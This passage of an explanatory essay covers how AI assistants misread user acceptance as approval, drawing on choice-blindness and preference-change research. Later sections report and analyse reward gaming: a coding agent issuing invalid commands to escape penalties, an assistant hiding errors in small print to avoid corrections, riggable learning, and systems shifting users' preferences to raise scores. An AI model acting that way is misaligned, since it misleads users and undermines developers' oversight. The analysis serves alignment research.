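These studies suggest that people catch errors when the evidence is in front of them and they know how to read it. They missed few misplaced shapes and fewer than one in five mistyped digits. A real figure from the wrong column was slightly harder to catch, perhaps because it looked plausible and appeared in the table. Most people missed errors they could recognise only by knowing specialist rules. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same tendency in medicine, where users defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify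 independently. Omissions are probably among the hardest errors to catch, but none of these studies reports how often people miss them.

An assistant that books travel can make every kind of error. If it types a hotel price limit of $15 instead of $150, the traveller will probably notice. They are a little more likely to miss that a flight is on the wrong Tuesday, because the booking looks correct. If the fare doesn't allow changes, they may need to know what the airline's fare codes mean to see the problem. Leaving out better hotels because of a price limit is an error of omission.

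These differences can distort what a learner infers even if every user checks carefully. Suppose the learner makes equal numbers of mistakes about dates and fare rules. If people correct 77% of the date mistakes and 31% of the fare-rule mistakes, as they did with comparable errors in the emissions tables, the learner will receive about five corrections about dates for every two about fare rules. It may infer that the traveller cares less about fare rules, or that its guesses about them are more accurate.

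### When there is no right answer to check against

To count missed errors, all these studies needed tasks with right answers: emissions figures established by experts, shapes with matching holes, mammograms and medical cases. If an assistant picks a window seat and the traveller leaves it in place, a researcher can't tell whether the traveller missed an error without knowing which seat they wanted, and only the traveller can say.

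The measured rates therefore don't transfer directly to matters of taste. People don't need specialist rules to know that they dislike the window, so some errors of taste should be easier to catch than a mistake in an emissions table. But errors of taste may also stand out less. A blood test can show that a diagnosis is wrong, but someone reading a slightly stiff draft of their letter can compare it only with how they would have put it, which they may not have thought about beforehand.

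Over-correction is also harder to define for preferences. In the emissions study, anyone who rejected a correct figure was wrong, whatever their reasons. If a traveller changes a window seat to an aisle seat, the change would normally establish that they prefer the aisle. It would be an over-correction only if they made it for another reason, such as distrust of the assistant, and would have been happier by the window.

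Researchers could ask people what they want before showing them a guess, and treat that answer as the correct one. But they would then count a traveller who asks for an aisle seat and keeps a window seat as having missed an error, even if the traveller noticed the seat and decided they preferred the view, because the booking record would look the same in either case.

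## When the guess changes what the person wants

Suppose the assistant books a window seat for a traveller who usually sits on the aisle. The traveller notices, thinks about it and finds they like the idea. A week later, they sincerely tell a friend that they prefer window seats. If the assistant had booked an aisle seat, the traveller would have said the same about the aisle. This traveller's preferences, θ, depend on the guess, but most reward learners are designed on the assumption that this can't happen.

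### Preferences formed during the choice

Standard economic theory assumes that people have stable preferences, which their choices reveal. In *Preference change through choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) suggest jokingly that few choices still fit this assumption. Many psychologists think that people form many of their preferences while choosing, from whatever they can see and remember at the time. This idea is known as preference construction (Slovic, 1995; Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006). In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) summarises it as the view that people assemble a preference when asked for it, rather than retrieving it from a stable store in memory.

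A traveller who has never thought about seats has to work out a preference when the seat map appears. They may think first of the view if the map highlights a window seat, or of stretching their legs if it highlights an aisle seat. Either preference would be sincere, and query theory describes one way it could form.

Some preferences are less flexible. A hungry person nearly always wants food, and a traveller with a bad knee will want an aisle seat even if the seat map highlights a different one.

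### Three explanations for the same answer

A traveller who would have set a price limit of $100 sees a guess of $60 and settles on $84. The guess may have affected them in three ways:

- **A changed report.** The traveller's answer has moved, but what they would choose when it mattered has not.
- **A changed preference.** The traveller now wants to spend less, although the guess told them nothing relevant about hotels or about themselves.
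- **Learning.** The guess told the traveller something useful, such as that decent rooms in that city are cheap.

Three tests help to separate these. The table shows what each explanation predicts in a clear-cut case.

| | Choosing again later, with no guess in view | Choosing after hearing that the guess was arbitrary | Choosing with real money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed report | Back to $100 | Back to $100 | Back to $100 |
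| Changed preference | Stays near $84 | Stays near $84 | Stays near $84 |
| Learning | Stays near $84 | Back to $100 | Stays near $84 |

A delayed choice can't distinguish a changed preference from learning, because both can last. Informed reflection, in which people reconsider after hearing where the guess came from, can separate the two. All three tests can mislead. People may repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent, or reject a guess to show their independence. Ariely and colleagues found that arbitrary anchors changed the prices people gave even when their answers were binding.

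### Choices people never made

An experiment using a card trick gives striking evidence that people can come to endorse something they didn't choose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph.

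People objected on the spot to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. People were no better at catching swaps between very different faces. They did better with unlimited time to choose, but still immediately caught no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces.

Participants explained these choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave reasons that could only apply to their original choice, such as a woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

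The researchers called this effect choice blindness. The swap might have changed only what people said, so the researchers later tested whether it also changed what people chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people went through a similar procedure and then chose again from all the same pairs, without any swaps. They picked the same face again 93.3% of the time when they had received the photograph they chose, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than not.

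The figure for unnoticed swaps may exaggerate the effect, because people probably miss a swap more easily when they barely preferred one face to the other. Weak preferences can't easily explain the gap between 56.6% and 93.3%, though, because the researchers assigned swaps at random and the 56.6% includes the swaps people noticed.

These results show that a repeated choice may be weak evidence of an earlier preference. People later picked the face they had been holding 93.3% of the time if it was their original choice, and 43.4% of the time if they had originally rejected it. Picking it again therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1 in favour of it being the original choice, compared with about 14 if the swap had not affected later choices.

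Some people might have switched to the swapped-in face simply because they had looked at it for longer. To check this, the researchers had another group hold the rejected photograph for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. This group stuck to its first choice in 78.3% of these pairs, compared with about 62% after a swap. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so familiarity may account for part of the effect.

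The second choice was a short version of the delayed test, since it took place in the same session. It had no consequences, and the participants didn't yet know about the trick. Even so, the result can't be learning from a good suggestion, because the swap gave people no new information about either face, only false information about themselves. The researchers favour self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they like partly by observing what they have done, so someone who believes they chose a face concludes that they must like it.

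Similar effects appear outside the laboratory and on more serious subjects. The Psychologist reports that in a supermarket study of jam and tea, trying to make people care more about their choice did not help them notice swaps. In two experiments, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues used the same method on political opinions and found that the resulting changes in opinion lasted (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018).

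Other researchers have tested whether people's preferences change when they only believe they have made a choice, with nothing swapped. In a study by Sharot and colleagues, people picked between two holiday destinations that they believed had flashed up too quickly to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, yet people later gave a higher rating to the destination they thought they had picked. A follow-up found some of these changes up to three years later. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a critical review, explains that such "blind" choices are useful because they reveal nothing about what the person likes. An ordinary choice can reveal a preference that an earlier rating measured badly, so a later rating may seem to show a change when nothing has changed.

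The effect of blind choices is small, averaging about a quarter of a standard deviation across four studies, and it doesn't always appear. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* found no change among 44 people who chose blindly between landscapes. One experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like* did include informed reflection. Before rating the faces again, its 22 participants learned that their choices between them had been random, but they still rated the chosen faces more highly than they had at first. That fits a changed preference better than learning, but the sample was small.

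A traveller usually knows that the assistant picked the seat, so these results may not fully carry over. But the traveller can lose track of this over time. If an assistant books several window seats, records that the traveller prefers the window and later shows them that preference in a profile, they may take it as a record of their own choices, much as the participants did with the swapped photographs.

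### Swapped preferences between AI responses

Developers train many language models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better, and Wu tested whether choice blindness affects these judgments too. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses and explained about half of their choices in writing. For four pairs per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

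One participant chose a response that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the response they had rejected, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

But few participants clearly adopted the swapped-in response. Participants' explanations drew on it in only 21% of the swaps, matched the response they had really chosen in 34.5%, and were too vague to match to either in 35.5%. A participant who criticised the displayed response without saying it was the wrong one also counted as not having noticed. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. This covert awareness matters a lot for judging whether anyone's preference changed, although Wu argues that it makes no difference to a company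 collecting the data, which records the same preference either way.

The sample was small. Each person contributed four of the 200 swaps, so the 95% interval of 86% to 94% is probably too narrow. The explanation page showed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory, whereas professional annotation tools often show both. Participants may also have had weak preferences about many of the pairs, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, close to chance.

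Participants never chose between the responses again, so the experiment shows that people often leave a false record of their preference uncorrected, but not that they adopted the recorded preference. Wu's claim that choice blindness changes preferences relies on the earlier studies of faces and politics.

### Suggestions that writers make their own

Writing assistants guess what a person is about to say, and the person can accept, edit or ignore the guess. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether slanted suggestions influence opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue that social media is either good or bad.

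The suggestions shifted the opinions expressed in the posts by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. On the full scale, the favourable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The posts and the survey measure opinion differently, so the comparison is rough, but a system that treated the posts as a record of people's opinions would probably overestimate how far those opinions had moved.

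Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. At the end, they asked participants what they had thought before. The assistants' slant had influenced these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. So after an assistant has shown someone its guess, it can't safely rely on what they say they used to want.

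Some of the shift could be learning, since the suggestions contained arguments that people might not have considered. The researchers doubt that this explains all of it. They would expect arguments to persuade people gradually, but the assistants influenced the first sentences as much as the last. Most participants also thought the suggestions were balanced. Neither point is decisive, because one early suggestion can teach someone an argument, and people can learn from a source without noticing that it is one-sided. Two groups can also learn true things from assistants that favor opposite sides and end up further apart in their opinions.

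Two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total, address some of these doubts. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

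Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had less effect than the live suggestions. If people were only learning from the arguments, the list should have worked about as well, unless they read it less carefully.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so it didn't have to rely on people's memories. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not move.

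The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The later message gave participants a chance for informed reflection, and the result suggests that they were not simply trusting a source they took to be neutral. They may still have learned something, because a biased assistant can give a sound argument, and someone who found it convincing has no reason to drop it. The experiments did not test whether the shift lasted for weeks or months, and participants faced no consequences for the opinions they gave in the survey.

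Warnings have worked in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI while classifying images of tissue samples. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuaded people less after they read claims that it was politically biased. Someone classifying an image can check the advice against the image, and someone arguing with a chatbot knows it is trying to persuade them, but a person who is still forming an opinion may have nothing to check a suggestion against.

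Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation of how suggestions influence writers. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions with a slanted assistant. Suggestions appeared whenever the writers paused, often before they had worked out what to say. The writers then switched from asking themselves what they thought to asking whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong".

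Many writers then made the suggestion personal. One accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then added an example from their own life to explain why they agreed. Writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything. But they could choose only among the ideas the assistant showed them, and even those who disagreed sometimes spent their next sentences arguing against the suggestion.

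Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that a topic appeared in a person's post were 3.97 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people wrote themselves. If a topic appeared in 20% of posts without a suggestion, these ratios would put it in about 50% and 29% of posts with one. Some of this association may run the other way, because the assistant continued what people had already written. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people wrote more about addiction and bullying with the critical assistant and more about global connections with the favourable one.

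An assistant that learns from edits can easily misread this kind of elaboration. A user who adds a personal story to a suggested paragraph seems to endorse it more strongly than one who leaves it untouched. The story may well be true and the endorsement sincere, but if the assistant had suggested the opposite conclusion, the user might have told a different story to support it.

### Was there a preference to distort?

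A traveller may sincerely want the window seat because the assistant picked it. The guess may have distorted an earlier preference for the aisle, or the traveller may have had no real preference until the guess led them to form one.

In the experiments with faces, people nearly always repeated their choice when there had been no swap. This fits a prior preference, but it also fits a preference formed afresh each time, because someone who compares the same two photographs again on the same day will usually reach the same result. These participants had also held the photograph they had chosen and explained their choice, which may have strengthened their preference for it.

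The 2013 paper argues against concluding that people who miss a swap had no preference to begin with. In a survey of moral issues in Sweden, people noticed only about half of the answers that researchers had secretly reversed. It would be odd to conclude that half of all Swedes have no real views on the most visible current moral questions. Yet the paper also describes it as paradoxical that a strong and lasting preference could give way to a card trick.

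People may have firm general preferences and work out the details while choosing. A traveller may know they want to arrive rested and spend little, but have no settled view about seats. In that case, some parts of θ exist before the assistant guesses, and others form in response to the guess.

If the guess distorted an existing preference, the traveller's acceptance is a missed correction, even though they would sincerely deny it. The assistant should then rely more on evidence from before the guess. Deciding what to book next is still difficult, because booking the aisle again would override what the traveller wants today in favour of what they wanted last week. People change their minds for many reasons, and others don't usually hold them to their old preferences. The case for restoring the old preference is strongest if the traveller would reject the new one after learning how they came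 to have it.

If a person had no preference before the assistant guessed, they had nothing to correct when they accepted the guess. Their acceptance still isn't evidence that the assistant predicted well. Suppose an assistant randomly books window seats for half of a large group of users and aisle seats for the rest, and 80% of each half later say they prefer the seat they got. At least 60% of users would then have endorsed either seat, so their endorsement isn't evidence of what they would have chosen unaided. Treating it as proof of success would also reward the assistant for shaping preferences instead of discovering them.

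A traveller with no prior preference about seats can still have a good reason to object to one. If they firmly want to arrive rested and can't sleep against the window, the assistant made a poor choice by booking a window seat, even if the traveller sincerely welcomed it when they saw the booking.

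## What happens when a learner takes acceptance as approval

A learner can be badly wrong about a traveller's preference even when that preference is settled and the booking does not change it. Suppose the assistant thinks a traveller is equally likely to prefer the window or the aisle, and it books a window seat. Travellers who prefer the window accept the booking 95% of the time. The assistant assumes that travellers who prefer the aisle catch the error just as reliably, and so accept the window seat only 5% of the time.

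On these assumptions, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds that the traveller prefers the window rise from even to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. But suppose travellers actually accept 60% of wrong seats, because they don't notice the error or don't think it worth fixing. The correction rate c is then 0.4, and the true likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. The probability should rise only to 61%.

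Repeated acceptances widen the gap, as the table shows.

| What the traveller does | Assistant's belief: 5% of wrong seats accepted | Truth: 60% accepted, with a fresh chance to notice each time | Truth: 60% accepted, with the same oversight each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts once | 19 to 1 for the window | 1.6 to 1 for the window | 1.6 to 1 for the window |
| Accepts five times | 2.5 million to 1 for the window | 10 to 1 for the window | At most 1.6 to 1 for the window |
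| Corrects the first booking | 19 to 1 against the window | 8 to 1 against the window | 8 to 1 against the window |

Someone who never opens the confirmation email fails to notice the seat on every trip for the same reason. Their fifth acceptance therefore adds no evidence beyond the first, and the odds never rise above 1.6 to 1, however often they fly.

A correction is still 8 times as likely when the seat is wrong as when it is right, because travellers change 40% of wrong seats and only 5% of right ones. In general, if people change a wrong guess with probability c and a right guess with probability o, a correction has a likelihood ratio of c / o against the guess, and an acceptance has a ratio of (1 − o) / (1 − c) in its favour. The correction is the stronger evidence whenever c lies between o and 1 − o, which is between 5% and 95% when o is 5%. Corrections are therefore usually better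 evidence that a guess was wrong than acceptances are that it was right. This advantage shrinks when people distrust the assistant and change many right guesses. If o were 30% and c were still 40%, a correction would have a ratio of only 1.3.

An overconfident assistant also gives later corrections too little weight. After five acceptances, it puts the odds in favour of the window at 2.5 million to 1. If the traveller then switches to the aisle, the odds fall by a factor of 19, to about 130,000 to 1. With the true rates and a fresh chance to notice each time, the odds would be 10 to 1 before the same correction and nearly even after it.

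### How an accepted error becomes the next guess

In a hypothetical example, an assistant books window seats for 1,000 travellers, of whom 500 prefer the window and 500 prefer the aisle. The booking is accepted by 475 of those who prefer the window and 300 of those who prefer the aisle. The assistant estimates that about 39 of the 775 who accepted prefer the aisle, but 300 do. If it saves a window preference in all 775 profiles, it will book the window for these travellers again and never observe how the 300 would have responded to an aisle seat.

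If people who prefer the aisle have an independent 40% chance of correcting the error on each trip, only about 8% of them will still have a wrong profile after five trips. If those who miss the error on the first trip also miss it on every later trip, 60% will keep the wrong profile indefinitely.

When a user accepts an error, an assistant can keep it without becoming more confident in it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called PAHF that keeps written notes about each user's preferences. When a request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question. It then acts, and revises its notes if the user corrects it. If the user says nothing, the notes stay the same, so a wrong note still determines the next action. The note also makes the agent less likely to ask a question, because the request no longer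 looks ambiguous.

In a test of this, simulated users asked a household robot to fetch and put away objects. After the users' preferences changed, a version that could ask questions but not learn from corrections succeeded in 35.7% of tasks. An agent with no memory succeeded in 44.8%, and the full PAHF agent in 68.8%. The version that could only ask questions rarely did so after the change, even though its notes were out of date.

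Liang and colleagues also prove limits on how many mistakes an agent makes when a user's preferences change K times over T tasks and the agent never faces an ambiguity it could resolve by asking. An agent that ignores corrections can't detect changes, so it makes at least about T/4 mistakes on average even if there is only one change, equally likely to come at any point. An agent that updates after its first error following each change makes at most K mistakes.

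The proof assumes that every error draws feedback that reveals the right action, so c is 1. In a separate shopping test, a program checked every purchase and gave feedback whenever the agent chose wrongly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. An error that draws no feedback is a different problem, because the agent has nothing to examine.

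The argument also covers users who miss some errors. If users correct each error independently with probability c, the agent makes an average of 1/c mistakes per correction. After each correction it stays right until the next change, so K changes lead to at most K corrections and an expected total of at most K/c mistakes. With four changes and a correction rate of 0.4, that limit is 10 mistakes, compared with 4 when users correct every error.

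An average correction rate can hide a much higher number of mistakes. Suppose users catch half the types of error 75% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. The average is 40%, but the expected number of mistakes per preference change is nearly 11, compared with 2.5 if users caught every type 40% of the time, provided the preference stays the same for long enough. If users always miss a particular error, the correction rate c is zero for that error and K/c sets no limit, so the agent repeats the mistake on every relevant task until the preference changes again.

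### When the learner has the wrong model of the person

If a traveller doesn't notice that they were given a window seat, an assistant that treats the seat as their choice is wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this type of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

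The study simulated people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava, and gave the robot a different set of possible routes from the one the person had considered. When both sets contained the best route, mistakes about the other options did little harm on average. The harm was greater when only the robot's set contained the best route. In that situation, the average loss was 0.228 units of reward if the robot's set also included every route the person had considered, and 2.059 if each set included routes missing from the other. The larger loss came mostly from a few very bad cases. In the worst of these, the person's route was the worst one in the robot's set, and the robot inferred that they wanted long routes through lava.

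A robot whose set includes all the person's options usually avoids this extreme, because the set contains at least one option that the person rejected as worse. The assistant lacks that protection when the traveller doesn't notice the aisle seat, because they considered only the window and rejected nothing. If they would have preferred the aisle, the window is the worst option in the assistant's set, and the assistant infers the opposite of what they want.

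A learner can also go wrong by assuming that people already know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* shows that an assistant can safely copy a person's most frequent choice if the person knows their own preferences and makes only random mistakes. But if the person is still learning and always chooses whatever has worked best so far, the same rule can leave both of them permanently stuck with a worse option. For example, a traveller whose only aisle seat was next to the toilets may avoid the aisle afterwards. The assistant then books only window seats, and neither finds out that the traveller would like most aisle seats better.

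In the paper's simulations of 50 choices, each successful choice was worth 1 point. Assuming that people already knew their preferences lowered the score by between 0.2 and 4 points for four of the five types of learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses the same problem, using the example of a film recommender whose users are still finding out which films they like.

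People may also misjudge how well a choice turned out. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who becomes less likely to notice an option's failures as they grow more confident in it. They prove that such a user has some chance of choosing an inferior option for ever, while an unbiased user with the same decision rule chooses inferior options less and less often.

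Biechy and colleagues also examine a simpler bias, in which the user misperceives a fixed share of outcomes. They prove that an observer who sees only the user's actions can't distinguish this bias from a difference in the options. For example, if an option turns out well half the time but the user mistakes 40% of its bad outcomes for good ones, the user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option turns out well 70% of the time.

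Acceptance rates hide missed corrections in a similar way. In the example with 1,000 travellers, 77.5% accepted the window. Half the bookings were right, and people corrected 40% of the wrong ones. But the rate would be the same if 81% of the bookings were right and people corrected 95% of the wrong ones. The assistant could not learn which explanation was true by booking the window for 1,000 new travellers.

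### What missed corrections do to training data

If a developer trains a model on these travellers' responses, 325 of the 1,000 labels will be wrong, 300 because the traveller didn't notice an error and 25 because the traveller made a needless change.

Wu tested how false labels affect a reward model, which learns to score AI responses from people's comparisons. He swapped the labels on a random share of 160,800 pairs of responses and trained two models of different sizes. He measured the margin, the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

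Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, which is how often they give the preferred response the higher score. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Even with 30% swapped, the smaller model scored above 61%, where guessing would score 50%. A model can keep ranking most pairs correctly while the gap between the two responses' scores shrinks.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. When scored by a model trained on the original labels, the responses picked by the model trained with half its labels swapped were no better than random picks. But that model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

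Swapping 30% of the labels also nearly destroyed the signal when Wu chose the closest comparisons, but left it largely intact when Wu chose the clearest ones. Missed corrections probably occur mostly on close comparisons too, since people often leave small errors alone. Each of these errors affects the user little, but together they may do disproportionate damage to the reward model.

Missed corrections also bias the data towards whatever the assistant guessed. Wu's random swaps would not bias an even split between window and aisle, because they go in both directions. In the example, 300 of the 325 false labels point to the window, so the data show 77.5% of travellers preferring it when only half do. Testing the model on more responses to window bookings would not expose the problem, because those responses would contain the same bias, and a model that always predicted the window would score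 77.5% on them.

### When unnoticed errors improve the score

The bias described so far is accidental, because the learner misreads evidence about θ in a way that favours whatever it guessed. A separate problem arises when developers score an assistant on how rarely people correct it, much as the edit-size penalty does for drafts. Training can then favour guesses that are hard to notice or change.

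Suppose one version of the travel assistant gets 80% of its bookings right and lists its choices at the top of the confirmation email, where travellers correct 90% of the errors. Another version gets 60% right and lists its choices in small print, where travellers correct 20% of the errors. With both versions, travellers also change 5% of the right bookings. In total, they change 22% of the first version's bookings and 11% of the second's. If acceptance counts as approval, the second version scores better, although it leaves 32% of bookings wrong and uncorrected, compared with 2% for the first.

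Nobody has to intend this result. If training keeps the small variations that lead to fewer corrections, it can move towards small print without any model of why small print works. Making the seat harder to change would also improve the score by reducing corrections.

A more accurate model of people reduces the accidental bias but can make the incentive more dangerous. An assistant that estimates θ can discount people's acceptances because it knows they miss 60% of seat errors, but one trained to minimise corrections can use the same fact to make its mistakes where people are least likely to correct them. Accidental bias leaves errors wherever people happen to miss them, whereas the incentive should shift errors during training towards the places people check least.

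Commercial systems already train on acceptances. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its scoring, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if they reject it, and making no suggestion scores 0. Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected score whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

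Programmers benefit from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, but the scoring rewards acceptance whether or not the suggestion is correct. A wrong suggestion that programmers accept 60% of the time would earn 0.35 on average. Programmers have to press a key to accept, so their acceptance is better evidence than a traveller's silence. But a learner that relies on such actions can mistake inaction for disapproval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with a response without copying it, so a learner that treats every uncopied response as a failure will be wrong about some of them.

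*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how another Cursor model learned to exploit gaps in its scoring. The model is a coding agent that the company can retrain on users' responses as often as every five hours. The developers at first discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The developers began counting invalid commands as failures, and they changed the scoring of edits after monitoring revealed the second problem.

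Both tricks reduced penalties without improving the work, though neither hid a wrong guess from a user. The developers argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because those users are trying to get things done. That safeguard works only for failures that users notice. The company measures success partly by whether the agent's edits remain in the code, and an edit with an undetected bug can remain as easily as a correct one.

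### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of agents that can steer what they learn about their own reward. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points to a banker, and medicine is worth 1 point to a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can decide the answer by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career follows, the child scores 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father.

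Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change, on average, what the process will teach it. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, π the agent's strategy, and e(h) the average reward function that the process assigns after h. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every strategy π, where the sum runs over all histories. The condition must also hold from every point partway through. If it fails, the process is riggable.

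A process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world, which its actions can reveal but not alter. If the parents always agree, for instance, asking either of them reveals their shared answer. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. For example, a coin flip might decide whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if it wins with that side. Before the flip, the program can reverse the reward, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. A reward for a white win and a reward for a black win remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

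The travel assistant's learning is riggable if it records whichever seat the traveller ends up with as their preference. If it books the window for everyone, it records a window preference in 77.5% of cases. If it books the aisle for everyone, and people respond to a wrong aisle seat in the same way, it records a window preference in only 22.5%. An assistant scored on satisfying recorded preferences could therefore score higher by initially booking whichever seat is easier to find.

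Using the true acceptance rates removes this opportunity. After booking the window, the assistant has a 77.5% chance of seeing an acceptance, which raises the probability that the traveller prefers the window from 50% to 61%, and a 22.5% chance of seeing a correction, which lowers it to 11%. The expected probability is still 50%, and it would be the same if the assistant had booked the aisle. An accurate model of missed corrections therefore makes the learning unriggable, as long as the booking does not change what the traveller wants.

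When learning is riggable, an agent may also avoid information that would lower its score. In one experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would have told the agent to become a doctor. As long as the agent asked neither, the learning process treated banker and doctor as equally likely to be the right career. The agent therefore went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own measure, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward. Similarly, an assistant that gains from leaving a preference unsettled has a reason not to draw attention to the seat.

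Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. They propose that the agent pursue the reward it would have learned under a fixed default behaviour, for example, the reward people would have specified if they had never switched it on. For the travel assistant, this could be the seat the traveller would have chosen without seeing the booking. The booking can't change that choice, but the assistant still has to work out what it would have been.

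### When changing the person improves the score

An accurate model of missed corrections is not enough if the guess can change θ itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse systems whose actions can change what a person wants. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every strategy that best achieves it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

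In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first showing scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the total is positive from the third showing onwards. The same reasoning could favour booking window seats until a traveller comes to like them, if window seats are easier to find.

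Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, even if he began to change his mind. Planning only a short way ahead removes the incentive for influence that takes time to work, but not the incentive for clickbait, which works immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

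One of the eight objectives scores everything by the person's final preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard method of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge responses after reading them. A travel assistant scored on whether travellers endorse their seats afterwards would also have an incentive to change their preferences. Removing that incentive would stop training from favouring the guesses that change people most, but a booking can still change a preference by accident.

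*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit influence through meta-preferences, people's preferences about how a system may change them. A traveller might welcome suggestions of unfamiliar hotels but object to an assistant that wears down their dislike of window seats by booking one every time. Even within those limits, the system would have to estimate the traveller's well-being partly from behaviour that its own bookings had shaped.

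## Recovering preferences from biased corrections

An assistant that books a window seat for everyone can't tell from the acceptance rate how many travellers want one, because some who accept want the seat and others just leave a wrong guess uncorrected. To tell these two groups apart, it has to see what similar travellers do when it books an aisle seat instead.

### Varying the guess at random

Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to book each traveller a window or an aisle seat. Of the travellers it books into window seats, 70% end up with a window seat, compared with 40% of those it books into aisle seats.

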